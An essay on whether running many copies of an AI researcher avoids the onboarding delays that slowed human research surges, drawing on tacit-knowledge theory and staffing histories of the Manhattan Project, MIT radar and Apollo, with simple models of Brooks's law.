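# Does copying AI researchers remove the onboarding delay that slowed human research surges?

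## What slows a growing research staff, and what copying an AI copies

A research surge is a rapid, deliberate increase in the number of people or AI systems working on one research goal. The Manhattan Project, wartime radar and the Apollo programme were surges of people. Some writers on AI now expect surges in which a company trains one capable model and puts many copies of it to work, most obviously on AI research. Each running copy is called an instance.

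A laboratory that hires 1,000 people does not immediately get 1,000 people's work. For months, many of them will ask where things are, which results to trust and which equipment to avoid, and the colleagues who answer will get less of their own work done. Onboarding is everything between a newcomer's arrival and full useful output, including the time colleagues spend teaching, and the ramp-up time is how long it lasts. If the laboratory instead starts 1,000 instances of an AI model, they run as soon as the software has loaded, but the laboratory may still have to wait before they are fully useful.

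### Three delays in a human surge

Recruitment is the time it takes to find and hire suitable people. General training is the time it takes to turn a capable person into a physicist, a machinist or a programmer, and it starts to slow a surge once the supply of trained specialists runs out. New staff must then learn local knowledge, which is what they need to know about a particular laboratory beyond general skill in the field. It includes the laboratory's code and conventions, its unpublished failed experiments, the quirks of its equipment and its leaders' current priorities.

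These delays don't always occur together. A laboratory that hires an experienced researcher from a rival does not have to give her general training, but she still has to learn how its data are organised. South Africa's nuclear programme had recruits who lacked training. According to *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007), the country had scientists in the 1950s who understood the theory but did not know how to build or run a nuclear programme, so it sent people abroad. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed the South African Atomic Energy Board, worked on a German breeder reactor at Karlsruhe and brought what he had learned home. Training abroad could not cover the details of plants that South Africa had not yet built.

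Local knowledge also slows a surge because only the people already doing the work can teach it. As a made-up example, a laboratory of 200 takes on 1,000 newcomers, each of whom needs an hour of an existing researcher's time a day. Each existing researcher then spends five hours of an eight-hour day teaching and has three left for research. Until the newcomers contribute research of their own, the laboratory is slower than it was before the surge. If it had hired 100 people instead, each existing researcher would have lost only half an hour a day. The teaching load grows with the size of the surge relative to the existing staff, and it may be barely noticeable in a slow expansion.

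An AI surge requires no recruitment beyond buying chips, and its owner pays for general training once, before the surge begins. Dwarkesh Patel starts from this contrast in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He writes that firms today are "extremely bottlenecked in hiring and training talent", whereas a firm whose talent is an AI can make as many copies as it has computers to run, and can spread the cost of very deep training over thousands of them. (He gave himself only a 25% chance of having roughly described how such firms will work.) Few people dispute these advantages in recruitment and general training, given a good enough model. They disagree about local knowledge, and the disagreement depends on what form that knowledge takes.

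### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Much of what is worth knowing about a laboratory isn't in its files, so even an AI that reads fast can't complete its onboarding by reading alone. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) quotes the slogan of Michael Polanyi, the chemist turned philosopher who made this point famous: "we can know more than we can tell".

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, as Carrigan quotes them, is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store it, copy it and pass it on by impersonal means, such as a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so people can't pass it on by impersonal means alone. They get it by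 practice or from someone who already has it, best of all in person. From the history of the bomb and the recollections of its designers, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons design stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing than to copying.

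The hard part of onboarding is learning what is both local and tacit. Some knowledge is only one of these. The password to the cluster is local but can be written down, while a feel for when a measurement looks wrong is tacit knowledge, most of which a physicist can take from one laboratory to the next.

That definition, with its parenthetical "and perhaps cannot be", covers both knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down and knowledge that nobody could write down, which are very different obstacles. Harry Collins, a sociologist who came to the subject by studying how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser, tried to separate them. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he names three kinds of tacit knowledge.

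*Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping it secret or does not realise that you need to know it. A friend who lends you her flat explains the alarm and the bins but forgets to mention that the hot tap turns the wrong way, because she stopped noticing years ago. Carrigan recounts how Iran's engineers had ample written information on building centrifuges but kept losing machines, which went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The story comes from a television interview with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, and Carrigan estimates that the problem delayed the work by probably some weeks. An instruction to wear gloves is easy to write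 down once somebody knows that it matters.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle, which most riders do well but can hardly describe. Collins thinks that science could in principle describe it fully, but a human learner given the equations would still fall off.

*Collective* tacit knowledge is what people pick up by living among others who have it. In a passage from his book quoted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, Collins observes that riding a bicycle in traffic differs in kind from keeping one's balance. The rider must know how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and the way to do this in Amsterdam is not right for Delhi or Beijing. No list of rules covers it, but a rider who moves to a new city soon learns it. Commoncog, a business site, also gives the example of Toyota's production system. Taiichi Ohno published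 its principles in 1988, and competitors read them and some hired Toyota's experts away, but they still could not reproduce the system, apparently because it depended on habits that a whole workforce shared. This is an anecdote about firms and has other possible explanations, but one would expect this sort of failure if some local knowledge belongs to a group and not to any single member.

Relational, somatic and collective knowledge are nearly always mixed in real work, and Collins points out that they feel alike to the person who lacks them. A new researcher who cannot get an experiment to work does not know whether she needs a fact, a knack or a sense of how things are done here. The difference matters a great deal for a surge, because Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit and that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee".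 He allows that somebody may one day explain the social as physicists explained gravity. Commoncog flatly disagrees with his view that machines will not acquire collective knowledge. Collins was writing before today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text by people living in societies, and it is at least unclear whether his distinction still holds.

Collins's critics also complain that he treats knowledge as a substance that people pass around. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, notes that Polanyi himself rarely wrote of tacit *knowledge* and preferred to speak of tacit *knowing*, an activity. Henry may well be right that both views are needed for most purposes, but Collins's is more useful here because onboarding is a question of how knowledge is passed on.

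### What a new instance starts with

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they hold its general knowledge and skill. All instances of a model have the same weights, but each has its own context, the text and other data available to it while it works. The context window is the limit on the context's size. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* reports, with some reservation, the common assumption that a model needs many examples to learn a concept in training but learns one quickly from its context. Learning from context does not change the weights.

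MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge combines two properties that go together in humans: nobody has put the knowledge into words, and nobody can transfer it without meeting the person who has it. In AI models, the two can be separated. A model may be able to tell good code from bad in ways that no one, including its makers, can spell out, yet copying its weights gives every instance that skill, along with everything else in the weights. (Collins might not even call the skill tacit, because he counts building a usable machine as one way of making knowledge explicit.) This is why the Dwarkesh Podcast essay can describe duplicating an engineer with "skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact", which would be impossible with a human engineer.

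But the weights contain a particular laboratory's knowledge only if somebody trained the model on it. Copying the weights alone yields an instance with all of the model's general skill but nothing that another instance learned on the job. Patel described a small-scale example in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) about writing with a language model paragraph by paragraph. The model's early suggestions were bad, but he rewrote them and explained what was wrong, and after about four paragraphs it began to make good ones. That improvement was lost when the session ended, because the next one started from the same weights and an empty context.

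Copying an AI also copies the context it has learned. If an instance has spent a week reading a laboratory's code, asking questions and making mistakes, every copy made at that point starts with what it learned that week. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relies heavily on this in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he foresees an AI worker that a company onboards "like a new human hire". In a later chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he grants that training 100 million human recruits would be difficult and says that with AI "you can just teach and onboard one of them—and then make replicas". On this account, the existing staff in the made-up laboratory above would have only one newcomer to teach, and the surge would take as long to ramp up as a single instance, however many copies were made.

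However, a context is limited in size, and a long job overflows it. The usual remedy is to write things down. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026), a study of AI agents in social science, distinguishes a chatbot, which keeps nothing between exchanges, from an agent, which reads and writes files as it works. Zhang's research tools save a log of their literature searches to disk after every query, so that none of it is lost when the software compacts a full context into a summary. Developers also write context files, which are guides to a project's conventions that an agent reads before it starts. Both kinds of file are easy to copy to any number of instances, but they hold only what a person or an instance chose to record, so they are open to the fault Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Patel complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an optimisation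 they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

A company might also be able to put local knowledge into the weights by retraining the model on records of its work. This would be one route to continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience on the job without the wait for a new model. In a comment on the June Dwarkesh Podcast essay, an writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, describes a gradual version in which a company retrains its model on fresh data every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. Every instance started after such a run would have the experience built in.

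None of these methods supplies knowledge that no instance has yet learned. If a thousand copies of an engineer who has never heard about the gloves work in a centrifuge hall, they will all ruin centrifuges. Once one of them has worked out the cause, all of them can know it within the hour, which is an advantage over human staff. The first discovery still requires breaking machines until one copy finds the cause, or a conversation with someone who remembers it. Copies also drift apart as soon as they start work. What one instance learns on Tuesday stays in its own context until something moves it, and by Friday part of it may be out of date because another instance has rewritten the code.

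How much that matters depends on how quickly a laboratory's knowledge changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that when the technology is ready and he has figured out how to make an AI do something, "it's done". This seems right for a fixed task, where the teaching effort per copy approaches zero as the number of copies grows. It applies less well to research, because the purpose of research is to change what the laboratory knows.

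Patel's January and June essays seem to disagree because they discuss different systems. The January essay imagines future systems able to do nearly anything a person can, while the June essay is about the models he was using at the time. Much of the disagreement over AI surges has the same source, so it helps to check which kind of system a claim is about. There are three answers to what a laboratory waits for when it starts 1,000 instances. The first is that it waits for almost nothing, because copying a trained and onboarded model removes the delay. The second is that waiting doesn't help, because copies cannot learn a laboratory the way staff do, however many are running. The third is that copies can learn it, but the delay moves to collecting local knowledge and keeping it up to date.

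## How the Manhattan Project, wartime radar and Apollo found and trained their people

Both sides of the argument about AI surges assume that large human projects lost time while newcomers learned the job. If the atomic bomb, wartime radar and the Moon landing were instead held up by a lack of uranium, factories and spacecraft, staff who needed no onboarding would have finished them only a little sooner. The staffing records allow only a rough test of this, because officials counted hires, resignations and vacancies, but hardly anyone seems to have timed how long a new physicist took to become useful.

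### A workforce that kept leaving

The US Army set up the Manhattan District, the organisation that built the atomic bomb, in August 1942. Its workforce peaked 22 months later, in June 1944, at 125,310 employees, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium, and at Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, is barely visible on Wellerstein's graph.

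More people joined the project than worked on it at its peak. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people worked on the project before the war ended. Turnover among Hanford's construction workers averaged 20% a month, so a contractor with 1,000 workers had to hire 200 every month just to stay the same size. At Oak Ridge the monthly rate was 17% in construction and 6.6% in the operating plants. With this much turnover, both sites were always onboarding new workers. Of those who resigned from Hanford construction, about a quarter gave illness as the reason and only 2% complained about wages.

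The Manhattan District's own personnel history, which leaves out Los Alamos, describes how it found these people during a national labour shortage. Paid recruiters toured the country. Under a system of manpower priorities, the US Employment Service sent applicants to the project before offering them any other job. When ordinary recruiting failed, the District borrowed electricians from their employers for 90 days at a time, and the War Manpower Commission made firms release machinists and toolmakers over their protests, even firms with urgent war work of their own. A 90-day loan makes sense only if the borrowed man is useful within a week or two. An electrician can be, because he already knows most of what he needs and can learn the rest from a foreman and a drawing.

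Los Alamos was much smaller and needed people with rarer skills. According to *Living at Los Alamos*, an account on the Atomic Archive website, the first estimate was 30 scientists. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith's *Manhattan District History* (1961) reports a later plan for about 100 scientists and a somewhat larger total staff. The working population outgrew both figures, doubling about every nine months. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973) puts the whole settlement, families included, at 5,675 people by the end of 1944 and about 8,200 during 1945. These are estimates, because the Army kept the population secret and took no census until April 1946.

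Doubling every nine months means that at any moment at least half the staff had been there for less than nine months. The teaching load was probably still bearable. If each newcomer took up an hour of a colleague's time every day for three months, each established employee would have spent about a quarter of an hour a day teaching, because that rate of growth gives 26 such newcomers for every 100 established employees. The laboratory imagined in the previous section, which took on five newcomers for every existing researcher all at once, had a far heavier teaching load. Los Alamos could hardly have expanded like that even if it had wanted to, because it could not find the people.

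### Recruiting physicists in secret

By late 1942 most American physicists were already doing war work. That November Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned his superiors that he could not promise to get the job done without substantially more staff. *Recruiting the Staff* recounts that he spent the first three months of 1943 travelling the country to recruit. In January he reported that only one of the men he had approached, Robert Bacher, had agreed to come. Bacher worked at the radar laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which wanted the same physicists. His colleague Isidor Rabi refused to leave it and agreed only to advise.

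The best recruits came in groups. *University Partners* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) describes a Princeton team under Robert Wilson that had been developing a method of separating uranium until Ernest Lawrence, a Berkeley physicist who favoured his own method, had the work stopped. Wilson called his people "a research team without a problem", and they signed up for Los Alamos together. Henry Smyth, the professor in charge of them, protested that nobody had told him. From then on, James Conant, who oversaw defence research in Washington, checked with the department head each time before Oppenheimer approached a recruit.

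Such groups often brought their apparatus too. Wilson's team first went to Harvard, learned to run the cyclotron there and took it apart for shipping. Other groups brought two particle accelerators from Wisconsin and a third from Illinois. Hawkins and colleagues credit this equipment with letting work start much earlier. A group that arrives with its own machine already has much of the local knowledge it needs, such as which readings to distrust and whom to ask about the vacuum pump. Of all the methods the project used, moving a group with its equipment comes closest to copying an AI that has already learned its job. But each group could be in only one place, so Princeton lost Wilson's team when it moved to Los Alamos.

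*Taking Care of Business*, another Atomic Archive page, refers to shortages "particularly of physicists". According to the official history, the hardest people to find were junior scientists and skilled technicians, whom the laboratory needed in large numbers. Senior scientists were few and well known to the staff, and many were keen to join. Secrecy ruled out recruiting trips to universities, so a dean from Brown University and an official who kept the national register of scientists recruited for the laboratory. Recruiters could tell scientists something about the project's purpose, but technicians and clerks had to accept an unexplained job in an unnamed place.

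The Army supplied many of the junior staff that Los Alamos lacked. In October 1943 it formed the Special Engineer Detachment there, partly to keep employees whom it would otherwise have drafted and sent elsewhere, and partly to bring in enlisted men with technical training. Most came straight from the Army's college programme, and some had never had basic military training. A count in May 1945 found that 29% held degrees, mostly in engineering, chemistry, physics or mathematics, and by October the detachment had 1,823 men. General education was the one part of their preparation that the laboratory did not have to provide, because the universities and the Army had already paid for it.

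The laboratory could lack housing even for the people it found, and Hawkins and colleagues write that the shortage constantly hindered recruiting and keeping staff. In November 1944 six teams of recruiters went out to find machinists, who had to leave their families behind and live in dormitories, and were paid an extra $100 a month for doing so. Of the 219 men recruited in November and December, a third had left by some time in January. The recruiters chose more carefully in a second drive in February, and by the end of June the two main shops employed 446 men.

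### How Los Alamos taught its newcomers

In April 1943, Robert Serber, a theoretical physicist from Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley, gave the first arrivals a set of lectures that the official history calls "a kind of indoctrination course". He began with the energy released by splitting uranium, which for a kilogram of the right isotope equals roughly 17,000 tons of TNT. Splitting a nucleus releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei, but in a small lump too many escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. The smallest amount that can sustain the reaction is the critical mass, and a heavy shell around the lump, called a tamper, reduces it by reflecting neutrons back. Serber then explained why the lump would blow itself apart within about a millionth of a second, before most of it had reacted, and why a stray neutron might set it off too early.

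With a tamper of ordinary uranium, he put the critical mass at 15 kilograms for uranium-235 and 5 kilograms for plutonium. Both figures turned out to be about right. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, since many of the assumptions were guesses. Edward Condon wrote up the lectures in 24 pages, which became known as the *Los Alamos Primer*, and later arrivals used it as an introduction.

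A few lectures were enough because little was known about bomb design in April 1943, and a good physicist could learn nearly all of it in a couple of weeks. The laboratory did not yet have failed experiments, awkward machines or habits of its own for newcomers to learn about. The *Primer* is therefore a poor guide to how long onboarding takes at a laboratory with a long history. By 1945 a newcomer to the explosives work had to absorb two years of results that were not in the *Primer*.

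The lectures led into two weeks of conferences in which the staff also planned the research, so they did useful work while they learned. *Another Lewis Committee* describes the first few months as a time of briefings and planning. This added little delay, because there was little else for the staff to do. The builders still held the laboratory buildings when Oppenheimer arrived in March, and space became available only during April and May. Equipment was scarce enough that somebody at a meeting on 30 March announced, with some triumph, that Berkeley had lent the laboratory a calculating machine. The car that brought sandwiches from Santa Fe tended to break down, and the only telephone line belonged to the Forest Service.

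Afterwards newcomers learned from seminars, internal reports and a weekly Colloquium, where scientists could hear about the whole laboratory's problems and progress. The Army would normally have told each person only what his own task required. Oppenheimer's staff resisted, and accepted an isolated site and severe travel limits in exchange for being able to talk freely inside the fence. But the Colloquium was open only to people with a scientific degree or similar training, and the enlisted men at the calculating machines often had no idea what they were calculating. Richard Feynman, who took over one such group, liked to tell how he got permission to explain the purpose to them. By his account, they had solved three problems in the nine months before that, and solved nine in the next three months. The explanation, which anyone could have given them on their first day, cannot account for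 all of the improvement, because he said they had also invented better methods and begun working at night.

At other times there was nobody to learn from. Edward Wilder, a naval officer whose recollections Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory printed with its history, arrived in March 1944 to work out how to machine high explosive, which he had heard nobody had done before. The implosion bomb needed explosive blocks shaped so precisely that their shock waves would squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. One of Wilder's first memories is of a man kneeling on a large piece of explosive, sawing it with one hand and hosing the blade with the other. His colleagues melted explosive in confectioners' kettles and carried it to the moulds in a rubber bucket.

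Wilder and his colleagues at first machined the explosive Baratol dry, because they believed water would dissolve its barium nitrate. Wilder left a piece in a sink overnight under a dripping tap and showed that the loss did not matter, and from then on they machined it wet. Later, Baratol pieces that had passed inspection would not fit the moulds for the next stage. He remembers working many nights before they realised that the material changed size after casting. An experienced colleague could have told Wilder either fact, but none existed, just as Iran's centrifuge technicians at first had nobody to tell them about the gloves. Those nights should count as research rather than onboarding, because a laboratory staffed entirely by veterans would have had to work them too.

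Once Los Alamos had worked out how to do something, it could at least teach others. Outside firms tried to make the moulds for the explosive blocks and failed. The laboratory's machine shops changed the design, developed a technique and sent people to show the firms how to use it. The laboratory evidently thought these visits were worthwhile, but Hawkins and colleagues do not say whether written instructions alone would have been enough.

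The clearest sign in this history that inexperience caused problems also comes from the shops. In January 1945 the personnel director argued that he had to hire mostly highly skilled civilians for the responsible jobs because the shops had so many young and inexperienced enlisted men. He was asking for permission to pay more, so he had reason to stress the point. According to the same history, the machinists who came through the Army were perhaps slightly better, on average, than the civilians.

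### Oak Ridge's calutron operators

At Oak Ridge, by contrast, engineers changed the job to suit beginners. One of the plants separated uranium with calutrons, machines based on Lawrence's cyclotron. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve than the rest and lands in a separate collector. Each machine needed constant adjustment. The Tennessee Eastman company, which ran the plant, put the controls on panels and hired local people to watch them, many of them young women not long out of high school. They learned within weeks to turn the knobs to keep the needles at the correct readings. Most found out what they had been making only when the newspapers reported the bombing of Hiroshima.

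Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the District, recalled in his memoirs that these operators got more out of the machines than Lawrence's scientists did. When he told Lawrence so, the two agreed on a contest, and Lawrence lost. Nichols thought this was because the scientists could not resist investigating the cause of every small fluctuation, while the operators simply corrected it. His account deserves some caution because he won the contest, but it is plausible, and it shows how little of a complicated machine its operator may need to understand.

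Short training also made the turnover tolerable. If 6.6% of operating staff leave each month and a replacement needs two weeks of training, about 3% of the workforce is in training at any time. With six months of training, the figure would be about 40%. The plant still needed engineers, physicists and maintenance crews to know where the needles should sit and to repair the machine when turning the knobs did no good. But it needed far fewer of them than operators.

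### What the bomb waited for

The planners required Los Alamos to have a bomb design ready for production by the time the plants had made enough uranium or plutonium to use in it. Los Alamos could lose time on training without delaying the bomb, as long as it still finished the design before the material arrived.

Los Alamos finished its work on the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima with time to spare. The weapon worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another, and a single group did most of the development. By early May 1945 it was complete except for its uranium, which Oak Ridge did not finish supplying until July, so better-prepared staff at Los Alamos would not have made the bomb ready any sooner. At Oak Ridge, the first calutrons failed in late 1943 because their magnet coils short-circuited, and the coils had to go back to the manufacturer. Training the operators better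 could not have prevented this. Finding builders may have mattered more. Wellerstein's figures show that the construction force at both plant sites took about a year to reach full strength, a delay due much more to hiring than to training.

The plutonium bomb is harder to judge. Los Alamos had planned to use a gun design for it too, but plutonium from the reactors released too many neutrons spontaneously and would have gone off too early. Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* records that the laboratory reorganised around implosion in August 1944. It then had less than a year to turn a difficult idea into a weapon, and this was when it most needed extra people who could work at once. Conant sent scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge, and a rocket group at the California Institute of Technology, which already had its own workshops, purchasing staff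 and experience of making weapons, took over part of the engineering. Even so, by the spring of 1945 Los Alamos and the California group had agreed that they did not understand each other's responsibilities and exchanged too little information.

Large quantities of plutonium began to reach Los Alamos in April 1945, and the test took place on 16 July. If the explosives had been ready a year earlier, there would have been almost no plutonium to put inside them. Slow onboarding could therefore have delayed the project by at most part of those last three months, and other problems could also explain that delay. A fire in the main machine shop in January set work back by about a week. As the test approached, urgent equipment orders multiplied so fast that the laboratory's procurement office had to split its top priority into three grades.

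Some urgent orders also arrived late. Oppenheimer called a meeting about them in May. One of the main causes was a shortage of staff in the purchasing offices in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago. Orders had increased greatly, but the number of buyers had not risen since January 1944, which the university's representative blamed on salary limits. This delay could fairly be classed as a problem of procurement, recruitment or salary policy. The shortage of machinists is just as hard to classify, because many came and then left over the housing.

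In their chapters on personnel, Hawkins and colleagues write at length about pay, the draft, housing and morale, but say almost nothing about newcomers who were slow to learn. This doesn't show that onboarding was easy, because Hawkins admits in his preface that the laboratory's success depended on accumulated experience and skill that an official record has to leave out. Vacancies were documented in memoranda, but an afternoon spent showing a new chemist how to make a thin foil usually left no written record. I think the evidence suggests that recruitment and materials were much bigger constraints than onboarding, though not that onboarding took no time.

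### Radar

MIT's Radiation Laboratory, where Bacher and Rabi worked, began in the autumn of 1940 with a few dozen people and employed close to 4,000 by 1945. Shortly before it opened, a British mission had brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a small device that generated microwaves powerful enough for a radar set to fit inside an aircraft. Lee DuBridge, the director, hired mainly nuclear physicists. Few of them knew anything about microwaves, but many had built cyclotrons and were used to making high-powered electrical equipment work.

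They learned partly from Edward Bowen, a member of the British mission who had developed airborne radar in Britain and stayed to help, and partly by working things out together. In one often-told story, Rabi tells his colleagues that the magnetron is simple, just a kind of whistle, and one of them asks him to explain how a whistle works. In early January 1941, about two months after starting, they had a crude set on a roof at MIT that picked up echoes from buildings across the river. Able people with the wrong specialism had become useful very quickly, but talent was not the only reason. They also had Bowen, a working magnetron and parts on order from industry.

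Most of the radar teaching was for people outside the laboratory, who had to maintain and repair the sets on ships, at airfields and in gun batteries. In 1941 MIT opened a radar school for Army and Navy officers, and several thousand attended during the war. Many first took an electronics course at Harvard or another university. Much of the training was general, followed by instruction on the particular sets each student would use.

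The wartime radar effort had no single finishing date that onboarding could have delayed, but the SCR-584, a radar set that aimed anti-aircraft guns, gives some idea of the pace. The laboratory's experimental version could track an aircraft automatically in 1941. The Army placed a large order in the spring of 1942, factories delivered the first sets in 1943, and the set saw its first major combat use at Anzio, Italy, in early 1944. Most of the wait came after the physicists had shown that the set worked. Manufacturers were preparing and building the sets while the Army trained crews to use them, so we can't tell from the dates alone which of the two held up deployment. Either way, the physicists' own ramp-up time accounts for very little of the wait.

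### Apollo

Apollo was the largest of the three surges. NASA grew from 10,000 employees in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, and its contractors' staff on the programme grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, according to the NASA historian Roger Launius. The quickest way to get an experienced team was to take over an existing one, as with Wilson's group from Princeton. In 1959 NASA hired some 30 engineers from Avro Canada after the Canadian government cancelled the fighter they were designing, and in 1960 it took over Wernher von Braun's rocket team of more than 4,000 people from the Army. Most of the rest worked for aerospace companies, which already had engineers, factories and ways of training recruits.

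Nobody had guided a Moon landing before Apollo, so NASA could not hire people with that experience. It staffed its Houston control room largely with engineers in their twenties and trained them by simulation. Instructors fed false readings to the controllers' screens, watched how they responded and reviewed their mistakes with them afterwards. Less than two weeks before Apollo 11 took off, the instructors simulated an alarm from the lander's computer. Steve Bales, the 26-year-old controller responsible for guidance, did not recognise it and called off the landing. The instructors told him he should have continued. Jack Garman, a young computer specialist, then listed every such alarm and what to do about it. During the real descent on 20 July 1969, the computer raised a related alarm, and Garman and Bales decided within seconds that the landing could continue.

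The engineers who had written the software understood those alarms. The controllers lacked this knowledge only because nobody had realised that they needed it, which makes it what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Once the simulation revealed the problem, a handwritten list was enough to fix it.

Software is the part of Apollo most like the work that AI companies now hope to hand to their models, and the part where it is hardest to rule out that adding people slowed the work. NASA gave the contract for the spacecraft's guidance to MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory in August 1961 and badly underestimated the programming. The software eventually took about 1,400 person-years, with some 350 people working on it at the peak. By 1966 it was late and too big for the computer's memory. NASA sent Bill Tindall to take charge, and he got the problem under control largely by cutting features.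 Fred Brooks, who managed a huge software project at IBM in the same years, later proposed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, and this may have happened at the Instrumentation Laboratory. Changing requirements and the computer's tiny memory also caused trouble, as did the way the programs went into the spacecraft. Workers at Raytheon wove each one by hand, threading wires through or around tiny magnetic rings. This took weeks, so the programmers had to finish long before a flight.

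We do not know whether the software would have delayed the Moon landing, because the spacecraft delayed it first. In January 1967 a fire during a launch pad test killed three astronauts, and NASA flew no crew until October 1968 while engineers redesigned the capsule. The programmers kept working on the software during those 21 months. The lunar lander was also late, which is one reason Apollo 8 orbited the Moon that December without one. If the capsule and lander had been ready in 1967, NASA might well have had to wait for the software.

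## The case that copying removes the delay

Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks drew it from managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. He added programmers when the project fell behind schedule, and *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) records his later conclusion that this had delayed it further. Part of the reason is the onboarding delay that copying an AI is supposed to remove.

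### Why new staff can slow a project

Brooks complained that measuring work in person-months, as managers do, treats people and months as interchangeable. He wrote that adding staff to a late project is like "dousing a fire with gasoline". The Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) describes training new staff as an investment, in which the project gives up some work now so that they can contribute more later. In Brooks's example, one of three experienced programmers spends a month training two recruits, so three person-months go to unplanned training.

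Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification. New staff do help if enough time remains. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a laboratory has 20 experts who each produce one unit a month when working full time, and it takes on 40 newcomers. During training, each newcomer produces a quarter of an expert's output and uses a quarter of an expert's time. The laboratory's monthly output is then 20 − 10 + 10 = 20 units, the same as before, even though its staff has tripled. Output rises to 60 units only when the training ends.

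Hiring fewer people would not have helped. If each newcomer produces a fraction *p* of an expert's output and uses a fraction *t* of an expert's time, then *N* newcomers change monthly output by *N*(*p* − *t*), which is zero for any *N* when *p* and *t* are equal. (With 80 newcomers in this example, the experts would be teaching all day, so the laboratory could not take more than that at once.)

If each newcomer needs half of an expert's time, output falls to 20 − 20 + 10 = 10. Over a six-month ramp-up, the laboratory loses 60 units of work, which it takes another month and a half to make up at its new, higher output. In general, the surge breaks even after *R*(1 + *t* − *p*) months, where *R* is the ramp-up time. A project that the 20 experts would have finished in six months takes seven, as Brooks's law predicts. The newcomers are well worth hiring for a longer project, however, since they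 cut a two-year project to 13 months.

Six months is a reasonable guess for the ramp-up time of a software developer. In *Developer Fluency* (2010), Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus used project records to count the tasks developers completed each month. In three small and medium-sized projects, the number levelled off within a few months of a developer's arrival, but in a large project this took up to a year. When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, they found that developers were still improving at the end of the three-year measurement period. Task counts give an estimate of *R* but not of *t*, because they do not measure how much of their colleagues' time the newcomers used.

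### Teaching one instance

Now suppose the laboratory runs 40 AI instances instead of hiring 40 people, and that each instance could do an expert's work once onboarded. The laboratory teaches one instance and copies it. If that instance learns as slowly as a person and needs half an expert's time, teaching it takes three expert-months, compared with 120 for the 40 people.

If *T* is the cost of teaching one newcomer and *c* is the cost of employing or running one, teaching and employing *N* people costs *N*(*T* + *c*), while teaching one AI and running *N* copies of it costs *T* + *Nc*. The teaching cost per copy is *T*/*N*, which is small for 40 copies and negligible for 40,000. The laboratory can also take on any number of copies at once, because only one of them needs a teacher.

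However, the laboratory still has to wait six months before it has a useful instance to copy. Its monthly output during that time is 20 − ½ + ¼ = 19.75, which is much more than 10 but slightly less than it produced before. If it starts teaching on the day it decides to expand, copying saves nearly all of the experts' time but doesn't shorten the wait.

To avoid the wait as well, the laboratory needs an instance that is already onboarded when the surge begins, or one that learns much faster than a person. Both seem plausible for an AI company that uses its own models in its research every day. Such a company would have been teaching an instance anyway, and could carry out the surge by buying more computing power to run copies of it.

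### An argument first made about copied brains

The idea of training one worker and copying it is older than language models. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, applied it to uploads, which are computer models of particular people's brains that are accurate enough to behave as those people would. He wrote that a copy of an upload would not need to grow up or learn a profession, and would be "immediately ready" to work. Training uploads would therefore be much like writing software, with a large cost for the first copy and a small cost for each additional one.

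Hanson gave a formula for this in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* He expected the wage for a job to fall to the cost of the worker's hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two such workers to compete for the job. The first two terms are the *c* and *T*/*N* in the example above.

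In his 1994 essay, however, Hanson's main example is an uploaded copy of a contract lawyer, which has all her skill but has to find a new job because she keeps the old one. Hanson notes that every job is somewhat different. A fast upload might soon get through the reading, but he thought that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with their colleagues. The copy would therefore not have to repeat law school, but it would still need onboarding unless the lawyer's existing employer copied her to do more of the work she was already doing.

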